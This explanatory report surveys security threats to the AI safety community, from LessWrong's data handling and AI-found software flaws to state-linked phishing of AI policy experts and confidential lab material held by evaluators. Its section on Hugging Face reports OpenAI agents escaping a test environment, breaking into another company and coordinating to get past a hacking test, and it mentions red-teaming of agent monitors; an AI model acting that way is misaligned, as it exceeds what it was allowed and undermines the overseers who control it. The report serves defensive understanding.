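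A team member called the promise to tell colleagues reasonable, but asked what the other promise would mean in practice. If a new user messages 20 people and one of them reports spam, can staff read only that message, or a few of the others as well? Taken strictly, the other promise would protect the spammer. A possible compromise is software that checks whether the 20 messages are identical without showing staff the text. The promise to tell colleagues might well stop a curious employee, though not a dishonest one, and it takes almost no effort.

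Another commenter, who accepted that the problem might not be urgent, said the main practical benefit of access logs is that they force a team to stop sharing passwords. This matters most when somebody leaves in a hurry and on bad terms. The commenter also believed that LessWrong stored nothing more sensitive than passwords and a few home addresses, overlooking the messages that had started the debate.

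### A false alarm at the EA Forum

A user wrote in the EA Forum's feature suggestion thread that they believed they had obtained private information through the forum's API, which lets outside programs request its data. They described the leak as substantial and possibly embarrassing, but not an emergency.

The user also worried that if they reported the leak, the Centre for Effective Altruism might decide the open interface was more trouble than it was worth and close it some months later, citing maintenance. The user did not think this would require bad faith, and admitted that they would do the same in the Centre's position. They wanted a public statement that the leak would not lead to restrictions. The person responsible for the forum replied that they had no intention of closing the interface, because they valued the experiments users built with it, and offered to continue by email.

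The user then looked at the data again and withdrew the claim. The information had been public all along, not leaked, and they had misunderstood what it meant.

The user's worry was still sensible. People who find a flaw are often the heaviest users of the feature that contains it, and they may not report it if they expect to lose that feature. The forum was right to reassure this user before knowing whether the leak was real, and right to suggest email, since a public thread about an unfixed flaw encourages other people to look for it.

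### The April 2026 statement

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding security flaws. The next day, RobertM published *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, broadly endorsed its account of the site's security. The team ran LessWrong much like a young start-up and did not aim to provide secure storage for sensitive information. It treated some data as private "in a social sense", avoiding looking at it out of courtesy although no technical barrier prevented this.

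The team had no immediate plans to change anything. It thought LessWrong was a poor target for criminals who attack sites in bulk, since the site holds little they can sell. Someone with a grudge might want to search an enemy's messages, but RobertM thought this unlikely because most people with grudges don't commit computer crimes over them. If publicly available AI models became able to break into the site on request, the team expected to fix the obvious flaws fairly quickly. It might pay for a full code audit if the price fell far enough, which had not yet happened.

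LessWrong has no bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. In the statement, the team asked people not to test the live site without permission. It warned that it would probably ignore an unsolicited report unless the report clearly explained how to reproduce the problem and the team could easily see that the sender was competent. Qualified volunteers could write in to offer to audit the code.

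A team of six or seven could easily lose a week to mistaken reports, so it needs some filter, but this one may also turn away capable strangers. METR benefited from such a stranger in May 2026, when an independent researcher found that outsiders could reach unpublished test results through one of its public services and reported the flaw. Attackers had already targeted the same service, though METR found no sign that they had noticed the flaw. METR took the service offline and paid the researcher a bounty.

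The comments showed that the team was doing more than the statement had suggested. When someone proposed using AI models to search the site's code for flaws, a team member replied that the team was already doing something like this, within the limits of their subscription. The latest models had found some vulnerabilities. A commenter who had worked for a security company doubted that anyone could just point a model at LessWrong and tell it to break in, but had not realised that the site's code is public, so a model can read all of it.

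The same commenter's argument that code is only part of the problem was better supported. They recommended several modest layers of protection, including tighter limits on who can reach what, and access keys that stay safe even if someone breaks into a developer's computer. The 2024 incident supports this argument, because an old key that still works is not a mistake in the site's code. A model could read all the code without learning that the key had leaked.

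The sharpest disagreement was over how likely a serious leak was. A member of the team put the probability of someone publishing users' private messages below 5% in almost any future they could foresee. Gwern, who wanted the site to delete old messages, asked how it could be so low when thieves had already targeted LessWrong for its AI keys. The team member replied that they meant only the chance that a thief would break in and then release everyone's messages, which would be legally risky and not very rewarding.

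So the estimate is compatible with a much higher chance of a break-in. It also leaves out a thief who reads one researcher's messages and never publishes them, and the team gave no figure for that risk. Candidates whose references are in those messages, and employees who have used them to report a superior, have the most to fear from such a thief.

The team's advice to keep secrets out of drafts and messages also comes too late for most of what users have already written. The team had not updated the statement by 31 July 2026.

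## Who might break in, and how has AI changed the odds?

Criminals have stolen AI keys from this community at least twice, and state-linked hackers have approached AI researchers. No one is publicly known to have broken into the forums, documents or chats to embarrass a user or read a hiring file, though some users think such an attack is plausible.

| Threat actor | Motive | Means | Public case against this community |
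|---|---|---|---|
| Automated criminals | Access keys, money | Software that tries huge numbers of sites | Yes: keys stolen from LessWrong (2024) and METR (2026) |
| A person with a grudge | Embarrassing an enemy | Usually little skill, perhaps an AI model | None, only an argument |
| Insiders | Curiosity, conscience or money | Access they already have | None at the forums; disputed dismissals at OpenAI |
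| Governments with legal access | Investigation, surveillance | Court orders to American companies | None, only an argument |
| Foreign intelligence services | AI secrets and contacts | Skilled staff with plenty of time | Yes: the TA419 campaign, aimed at AI researchers |
| AI agents acting outside their instructions | Finishing a task | Many agents working at once, day and night | None against a safety group; OpenAI's agents broke into another company |

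The criminals are the easiest attackers to predict. In both thefts they wanted free use of AI models, and there is no sign that they knew or cared what LessWrong or METR does. They also use ransomware, software that locks a computer's files until the owner pays. In *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, RobertM says everybody is already a target for ransomware, since it works equally well on anyone's laptop.

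A person with a grudge has more reason to read private messages, but usually less skill. The nearest comparison is a breach at the browser game NationStates. According to Risky Bulletin's *Plone CMS stops supply chain attack*, a player who hunted for bugs in the game got into its main server and downloaded the source code and user data. The breach exposed emails, passwords and IP addresses. The player apologised and may simply have been too curious, but an angry player with the same skills could have published the data.

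Insiders already have access, and people often disagree about who counts as a threat. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told the reason was how Korbak communicated with METR, which Korbak considered part of the job. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether anyone leaked anything.

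A different kind of insider is the remote worker hired under a false identity. Microsoft reported in March 2026 that North Korean IT workers use AI to write their job applications, disguise their voices in interviews and keep up with the work once hired. No AI safety group has publicly reported hiring one. But a nonprofit that recruits engineers entirely over video calls, and soon gives them its database credentials, would be fairly easy to fool.

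Governments can often get data without breaking in. Most of the services this community uses are American, so a US court can order Google, Slack or Discord to hand over the data they hold. Services elsewhere also cooperate with the authorities. Schneier (2026) noted in April that Proton Mail, a Swiss email service popular for its privacy, had shared user information with the police. There is no public evidence that a government has obtained this community's private discussions, but such orders are often secret, so this is weak reassurance. An agency with a whole movement's messages once needed people to read them, but an AI model can now sort them by topic or political attitude in very little time.

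AI probably changes the odds least for foreign intelligence services. They could always spare two people for a week, which would roughly cover the 50 to 100 hours in the LessWrong team's 2021 estimate. Cheap AI matters more for people who lack the skill, or who have it but didn't think LessWrong was worth the time.

### Is LessWrong worth attacking?

RobertM called LessWrong a poor target because it holds little that criminals can sell. He thought that even if a thief offered the database for sale, somebody with a grudge would be unlikely to buy it and risk prosecution by using it.

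Gwern called this attitude too complacent. Some users who now hold important positions work in cryptocurrency, and Gwern thought that alone would justify a serious hacking attempt. A message that was worthless when its author was a student may be useful to a blackmailer now that the author is rich. Gwern also cited the stolen AI key as proof that attackers already had one reason to break in.

Other commenters suggested more targets. One thought a hostile AI might want the drafts and messages of the many AI researchers who use the site. Another listed AI company employees who share information and people who organise politically to stop AI development.

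The team and Gwern both seem right, because the team is describing the typical message and Gwern is describing the few most valuable ones. LessWrong is a poor target for a criminal who attacks thousands of sites and cares about the average return. But the other users' dull messages don't matter to someone who wants one particular person's messages.

Whether a site is worth attacking also depends on what the attack would cost. Suppose a thief expects to make $300 from LessWrong's database. At $100 an hour, the 50 to 100 hours in the team's estimate would cost $5,000 to $10,000, so the attack would lose money. If an AI agent could attempt the same work for $100 and succeed half the time, each attempt would bring in $150 on average, a $50 profit. All these figures except the hours are invented, but they show why the team's argument gets weaker as attacks get cheaper, even if the site's contents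 are no more valuable than before.

### What Claude Mythos could do

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software before attackers had a similar model.

To break in through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, assessed the two skills separately. On its index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Mythos Preview could often develop an exploit that let the attacker run any code they liked, which earlier models could rarely do.

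The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Serious recorded flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview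 found one more flaw, of low severity.

LessWrong's code is public, so older models could already search it for flaws. An amateur still had to turn one of those flaws into an attack, and Mythos Preview was much better at this step than they were. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that early adopters needed skilled people to direct the models and check the results. By July, AI agents had broken into a large company's servers with nobody directing them.

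### More flaws on record, and more that attackers use

The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222, compared with another tracker's total of 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of what the company was seeing to the use of AI to search for flaws. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has stayed steady.

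If attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, twice as many flaws means twice as many attacks to defend against. At 1.4%, attackers would have used about 670 of the flaws from 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded so far in 2026. Google's analysts count far fewer exploited flaws, presumably because they count more strictly, but their numbers are rising too. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds.

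Flaws found with AI don't seem to be especially dangerous. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was so far helping people who research flaws more than those who exploit them.

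Small teams may have more to fear just after a fix comes out. According to Greig, Google's analysts found that hackers are getting better at using AI to study published fixes and attack the flaws those fixes repair. Anyone who hasn't installed the fix is then an easier target than before it existed. A busy small team may well leave an update until next week, and that delay has become riskier.

This makes it harder to follow RobertM's advice in *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* to wait a few days before installing new versions of the third-party components a program relies on. Attackers sometimes hide malicious code in these components, and others often discover it within days. Waiting protects against malicious updates but also delays fixes for known flaws, so someone on the team has to read the security notices and decide which updates can't wait.

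### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, many website operators had to make that decision at once because of PHP2Shell, the nickname for two flaws that could let an attacker who hadn't logged in run code on a PHP site's server. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites, including every site built with WordPress. LessWrong's software doesn't use it, but a small nonprofit's public website quite possibly does.

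Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024. The bugs, which were more than a decade old, went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Earlier in 2026 the security firm Calif, which also examined METR's stolen key, used AI to help develop working exploits and told the foundation that maintains PHP. Leaving a bug unfixed because nobody can exploit it is therefore safe only until somebody can, and AI is shortening that period.

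The PHP team released emergency fixes on 21 October. News of the flaw had already spread, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit it to 17 October. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to update immediately and to consider taking systems offline if they couldn't. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Some Japanese banks went offline.

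The expected wave of mass break-ins did not arrive. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked. Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than it had expected, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Six days later, however, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries.

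People still disagree about whether the alarm was excessive. No mass attack occurred, but millions of sites installed the fix or went offline, and nobody can know what would have happened to them otherwise. Closing a website for an afternoon disrupts a small team very little, so the precaution was sensible even if the danger turned out to be modest.

Installing the fix didn't show whether someone had already broken in. Heaton (2026), in *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today*, passed on Amazon's advice to look for signs of a break-in from 17 October onwards. A team can do that only if its records go back that far and include the relevant events. LessWrong doesn't log who looks up what in its database, so it would have trouble telling whether an intruder had already exploited a flaw in its own software.

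### Cheaper reading of stolen text

Most private messages are dull, and until recently that gave them some protection. If a thief stole 100,000 messages of 100 words each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about four months of full-time work to get through them. A language model can read them in hours, probably for less than a few hundred dollars, while searching for affairs, insults, illnesses and job applications.

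Criminals already use AI this way. Microsoft reported that they use it to summarise stolen files, pick out the most sensitive ones, decide how much ransom to demand and write the threatening messages. At the time, people still chose the targets and made the main decisions, and Microsoft had seen only early experiments with more independent agents.

RobertM expects blackmail to change accordingly. Today's mass blackmail emails are mostly bluff. The sender threatens to tell the recipient's family that they watch pornography, without knowing whether they do or who their family is. With a stolen database and a language model, the sender could quote a real message and name the colleague the recipient insulted in it. RobertM advised people to behave virtuously and, failing that, not to post the evidence online, even from an anonymous account.

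There is no public case of someone using AI to find blackmail material in messages from the community's forums. If it does happen, the victims may not be well known. A criminal would never have taken an afternoon to read messages in order to blackmail a junior researcher for $500, but might pay a few cents for a model to read them. Similarly, someone looking for gossip who would never read through a leaked archive might still ask a model what their former colleagues had written about them.

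### Cheaper audits for defenders

Defenders can use the same models, and the LessWrong team already does. Professional audits used to be out of reach for most nonprofits. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, told Anthropic's programme that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

Fewer false alarms may help a team as small as LessWrong's more than a longer list of flaws, because an engineer with one free day could spend it on repairs rather than on checking false reports. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by developing an exploit for it. It was also better at judging which flaws were serious.

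Fixing flaws is still the slow part. VulnCheck noted that Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing by midyear, of which 126 had led to published entries in the public catalogue of flaws. Some of the rest were probably duplicates or too minor to list, but most are likely missing because people haven't dealt with them yet.

Even with cheap audits, attackers also have an advantage, because the team has to fix every serious flaw in LessWrong's public code, while an attacker running the same model needs only one that the team missed or hasn't fixed yet. Gwern expected freely downloadable models to match the best private ones within about a year. Attackers could then use them without any company watching for misuse or refusing requests. The team's best chance is to search for flaws first and search again whenever a better model comes out.

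### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that AI agents had carried out the whole attack and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether they had reached customers' data.

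Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents they were. Later that month, OpenAI revealed that they were its own. The agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face to get information they needed for a task. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past a common test of hacking ability.

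The incident shows that AI agents can breach an outside organisation without anyone telling them to, but not that they single out AI safety groups. Hugging Face is a much bigger and more obvious place to look for AI data than a nonprofit's shared folder. Small sites are at risk too, though, since OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki that year.

The agents' goal is the most worrying detail for evaluators, who write tests and store the answers. An agent trying to pass one of those tests would have a reason to look for the answers in an evaluator's files, even if it had no use for anyone's personal information. This is only an inference from one incident.

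Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself. After its automated monitoring detected the intrusion, the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety rules blocked the work because the models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A small nonprofit could do the same only if it had suitable hardware and had kept a record of events.

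### Assistants with access to documents

More people are connecting AI assistants to their email, calendars and shared documents, or letting AI tools transcribe their meetings. An attacker who gains control of such a tool may be able to read whatever its owner has connected to it. An assistant with access to a whole shared drive could expose the hiring folder, even if its owner has only used it to summarise meeting notes.

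Attackers have begun to exploit flaws in AI agents, office automation tools, and the gateways that connect programs to AI models, according to VulnCheck's findings for the first half of 2026. Risky Bulletin reported that Moltbook, an AI platform, had exposed one of its backend databases. Neither source describes the theft of an AI safety group's documents.

The closest case in this community is METR's stolen key, which leaked through a researcher's app for running AI agents. If a folder of company reports had been connected to the same app, the theft could have been far more serious. No AI safety group appears to have reported a leak through a meeting transcriber.

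## How have state-linked hackers approached AI researchers?

In the best-documented case, the hackers emailed a few people who work on AI policy, using the names of experts those people would know, and invited them to collaborate. They didn't exploit a software flaw. The security company Proofpoint calls the group TA419 and believes it is aligned with China. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes the group's July 2026 campaigns. According to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026), it came out on 1 October and was the first public report on TA419.

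### The invitations

Since at least April 2025, TA419 had been trying to steal logins from people at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan. In February 2026 it posed as a senior employee of Anthropic and asked an AI policy analyst at a US think tank for feedback on the military's use of Claude. The subject was highly controversial at the time, according to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026). The request was plausible because the analyst probably had opinions on the subject and Anthropic might well have wanted to hear them.

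The group sent more emails starting on 8 July, first posing as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office, and later as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. It invited people to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to help with a report on AI export controls for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations.

The first message seems to have been meant only to start a conversation, and it didn't ask for a password or lead to a login page. People who replied then received a link, supposedly to more information. This approach helps an attacker because a polite invitation contains little that an email filter would flag, and someone who has already answered "Lynne Parker" will expect her to send documents.

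Woollacott (2026) reports in *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* that the link led to an imitation of a file-sharing page on OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service, behind a fake Microsoft login window. People who comment on drafts for a living often see file-sharing pages like this. Stan (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that some of the later messages carried malicious files instead, while Otto and Mascellino describe only the fake login.

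TA419 also registered web addresses resembling those of real organisations, including the Heritage Foundation and the World Economic Forum, so a quick look at an address is not a reliable way to spot a fake.

The only target whose name is public is Alex Engler, whom Reuters identified. He is a former White House official who heads the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy. The false Parker invited him "to join a new AI policy project", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Engler thought the email felt "slightly, nebulously off", asked other people in the field about it, and realised that the sender was an impostor. He doesn't seem to have spotted a specific warning sign, such as a misspelt name or a strange request.

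The real Parker knew of two people, including Engler, who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July. The public warning came about twelve weeks later. Proofpoint may have had good reasons to wait, since investigators often want to watch a group before revealing what they know about it. But people who get these emails can warn their colleagues the same day, and in a field this small the attackers may well target one of those colleagues next.

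### Why one-time codes didn't help

A one-time code stops a thief who has only the password, but TA419 got around this by having the victim do the logging in.

The victim logged in to Microsoft through the attackers' page, which passed everything the victim typed to Microsoft and showed the victim Microsoft's replies. Microsoft accepted the password and one-time code because both were correct and the code was only seconds old. It then sent back a session cookie, a small piece of data that a browser presents to show that it is already logged in. The cookie went to the attackers' page, and the attackers kept it.

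The hackers could then use the account without the password or another code until the session ended. Mascellino reports that TA419 also made the stolen sessions last longer. The login could pass the extra access checks that some organisations set up, because a real employee was completing it. Changing the password doesn't always end a stolen session, so a victim also has to sign the account out everywhere.

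A one-time code confirms that the person typing it has the right phone, but they can still type it into a fake page. A passkey would have stopped this login because it works only with the genuine site. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) gives the same explanation for a different campaign, in which attackers intercepted logins as they happened and so got past every kind of two-factor authentication that isn't designed to resist phishing.

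That other campaign reached more than 35,000 users at 13,000 companies between 14 and 16 April 2026, and 92% of the emails went to organisations in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Phishing campaigns continue to improve sophistication and refinement*. The emails looked like internal company notices, and some assured readers that they were authentic. So stealing a session doesn't take an intelligence service, and a nonprofit too obscure to interest one could still receive an email like this. One-time codes are still worth using, because many thieves have only a password.

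The published accounts of TA419 concern Microsoft logins, and much of the AI safety community works in Google Docs, but the same trick can work on any service that accepts a password and a typed code.

A stolen session can also expose people who never received the email. The attacker can see whatever others have shared with the account's owner, such as a colleague's unfinished draft or a reference for a job candidate. The attacker could also continue the owner's existing conversations from the real address, so checking the sender's address would not reveal the deception.

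### Fewer than ten targets

Proofpoint told Reuters that the campaign targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, among them experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. The company took this as a sign of "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Proofpoint presumably sees mainly its own customers' incoming email, so the true number of targets may be higher.

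TA419's targets were policy experts. Nobody has reported that TA419 wrote to people who study alignment or test models, so the case is only indirect evidence of how hackers approach them. But the two groups overlap. Many AI safety organisations employ policy staff, and a technical researcher who advises a government on AI rules would fit the description of TA419's targets fairly well.

It is also unknown whether the campaign worked. Otto notes that the report did not identify any victims or state whether the hackers got into any accounts. A small campaign can succeed even if most people are careful, because an attacker who wants to know what a small circle of experts is planning may need only one of their inboxes. If nine people receive the email and each independently has a 10% chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. The 10% is invented,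 and the real chance could be higher or lower for a well-researched email from a familiar name.

Proofpoint linked TA419 to China because of the malware the group had used, the servers and web addresses behind the attacks, and the targets, which matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. The targets are the weakest evidence, because several governments and some companies would like to know where American export controls are heading. The malware and servers are more specific, but outsiders must rely largely on Proofpoint's reading of them. Otto notes that the report does not directly link the activity to the Chinese government. China has long denied conducting cyber espionage, and its embassy in Washington did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment.

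The emails are well established, because Engler and Parker both described the false messages to Reuters themselves. The hackers' nationality and employer rest mostly on the judgement of Proofpoint, which sells protection against malicious email and so benefits when people worry about it, but a recipient has to take the same precautions whoever sent the emails. Parker thought the allegation against China made sense, given the competition between the two countries over AI, but was cautious about whether the hackers were really after information on policy plans.

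### Earlier impersonations

In May 2024 Proofpoint described an earlier campaign against American AI specialists in companies, universities and government. It became known as SugarGh0st, after the malware it used. The sender claimed to be having trouble with an AI tool, asked the recipient to pass some questions on to technical colleagues, and attached a file containing the malware. Again there were fewer than ten known targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. That October, OpenAI said the same group had written to its employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI's defences had stopped the messages before they reached their inboxes.

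In 2025 hackers posed as John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. They emailed trade groups, law firms and government agencies to ask for their views on proposed sanctions against China. A House committee attributed the emails to hackers linked to the Chinese state, according to Mascellino.

Each request was one the recipient might easily have received from a genuine sender. Companies that make AI tools do hear from confused users, and congressional offices do ask lawyers to comment on bills. The technique changed more than the approach. SugarGh0st depended on somebody opening a file, so distrusting attachments would have been a good defence against it, but would have done nothing against TA419's login page.

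Non-Chinese groups do this too. MITRE's *Social Engineering*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, records that Star Blizzard, a group the British government has tied to Russian intelligence, created email accounts in the names of experts in its targets' fields. According to IRONSCALES's *AI Personas, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of Trust (Part 2)*, a blog post by another email security company, OpenAI reported in June 2025 on fake journalists who asked experts for comment. The same report covered a separate campaign in which people made up whole organisations, with logos and social media profiles whose pictures and biographies were AI-generated. A website and a few staff profiles are therefore now weak evidence that an organisation exists.

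Unlike an accountant, an AI policy analyst might not be surprised to hear from a former White House official, and may even be hoping to. Much of the work in this field involves commenting on strangers' drafts, joining panels, talking to journalists and answering people who found a post interesting. Ignoring all of these messages would make an analyst safer but less effective at the job.

Because the work is public, an attacker can also research a target easily. A think tank's website lists its experts and their publications. A few comment threads on a forum will show whom a researcher respects and which arguments the researcher feels compelled to answer. An impostor can use all of this in an email without breaking into anything.

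### Recruiters and job applicants

Some impostors offer work. In April 2025 American counterintelligence officials warned current and former government employees that Chinese intelligence was approaching them online by posing as consulting firms, recruiters and think tanks. AI policy groups employ quite a few former officials, including Parker and Engler. Britain's MI5 issued a similar warning to Parliament in November 2025, naming two LinkedIn recruiter profiles that it believed were run for Chinese intelligence. Ministers said think tank staff and economists were among the people of interest. The Chinese embassy in London called the allegation a fabrication.

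Both warnings are about government and policy circles in general, not AI safety groups. They matter here because a false recruiter may never need to steal a login, in which case login protection wouldn't help. The recruiter usually pays for a short report based on public information, then for another, and gradually asks for things that aren't public. Someone at an evaluator who had seen an unreleased model's test results could reveal them in a paid phone call.

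Some state-linked operatives pose as job applicants. North Korean IT workers have obtained remote jobs under false names, and OpenAI's June 2025 report also covered fake job applications. Hiring is hard to defend because recruiters have to open documents from strangers. A group that warns everyone about unexpected files probably still has to make an exception for CVs.

Impostors can also pose as existing colleagues. MITRE's catalogue describes criminals who persuaded companies' IT help desks to reset employees' passwords and two-factor logins. At a small nonprofit, the request would go to an operations manager instead of a help desk, and that person would naturally want to help a supposed colleague who says they have lost their phone and have a flight in an hour.

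### Checking an invitation

Proofpoint expects TA419 to keep impersonating real experts. It advised likely targets to treat an unexpected approach about their subject as a possible first step in an attack, and to confirm it "via another independent medium". An email could be confirmed by a phone call, or by a message to an account the recipient already knew about. Contact details in the suspicious email are unsuitable because they may lead to the impostor.

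Asking the person is more useful than looking up the project. The advisory committee had no history because TA419 had made it up, but a real committee founded last week would have none either. The real Parker could easily have said whether the committee existed.

Engler knew people he could ask. A student or an independent researcher may know nobody who has met the supposed sender, and may be more flattered by the invitation and more afraid of offending an important person by doubting it. Well-known figures could help by being easy to reach through a public profile and by answering without offence when someone asks whether an invitation is really from them.

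It would also be a mistake to stop answering strangers. AI safety already relies heavily on personal contacts, and newcomers would suffer most if established researchers replied only to people they knew. TA419's targets risked little by answering the first email. The danger came when the stranger sent a link and a page asked them to log in, which was a natural time to check with the real Parker.

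## What happens when confidential lab material reaches outside safety groups?

AI companies also deliberately share confidential information with nonprofits. A nonprofit evaluator can learn a fair amount by testing a model that anyone can buy, but it needs the company's help to learn how the model behaves without safeguards, how it reasons in text that customers never see, or what recently went wrong inside the company.

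METR sorts company data into four classes. Of the two most sensitive, one covers results, hidden reasoning and access keys for models the public can't use, and the other covers business secrets such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its draft report with and without redactions, then gave further evidence in writing and in conversation. When METR reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it received a version with five passages that were not in the public one.

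METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes a March 2026 project in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A list of unfixed weaknesses in a working monitoring system must be among the most dangerous documents an evaluator can hold, because a thief or a misbehaving AI could use it to avoid detection.

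Evaluators may soon hold confidential lab material year-round. METR (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing each model at release.

People can also carry secrets with them when they change jobs. Mikita Balesni helped found the evaluator Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Before they worked at OpenAI, they and Tomek Korbak started a paper, with authors from across the industry, on keeping an AI model's chain of thought readable. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working through a problem. Joint projects like this need many conversations between people who know and like each other, and nobody signs a contract before each conversation.

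### METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

Formal arrangements between labs and outside groups have contracts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Under the terms it describes, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text, but METR could reveal that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it.

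Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the company's right to redact. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust because they can't see the removed evidence. METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another expert might have reached a different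 conclusion from it.

OpenAI let outside investigators into its offices after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days there between late July and mid-August and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clarify how the datasets had been built and run more experiments, and then to work with a fuller set of transcripts. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

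OpenAI could remove non-public information here too. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said it knew of no important redactions beyond those the report described.

METR also admitted that it relies on good relationships with AI companies. It knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. An outsider can't easily tell whether an evaluator is holding back to protect confidential information or to keep its access.

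### Keeping other people's secrets

Evaluators can reveal secrets in conversation as well as through their computers. In a February post on confidentiality, METR (2026) said that it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions and learn about less obvious slips, such as naming a company in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room.

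A METR employee can also accidentally leak information by confirming that METR does not have access to something. If the employee truthfully denies having three companies' new models and then declines to comment on a fourth, the listener can guess that METR has the fourth. The employee therefore has to decline to comment on all four, even when the answer is no.

Groups that hold secrets also attract attackers. In May 2026 somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and used AI agents to search for flaws. METR shut down nearly all its public services and suspended its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

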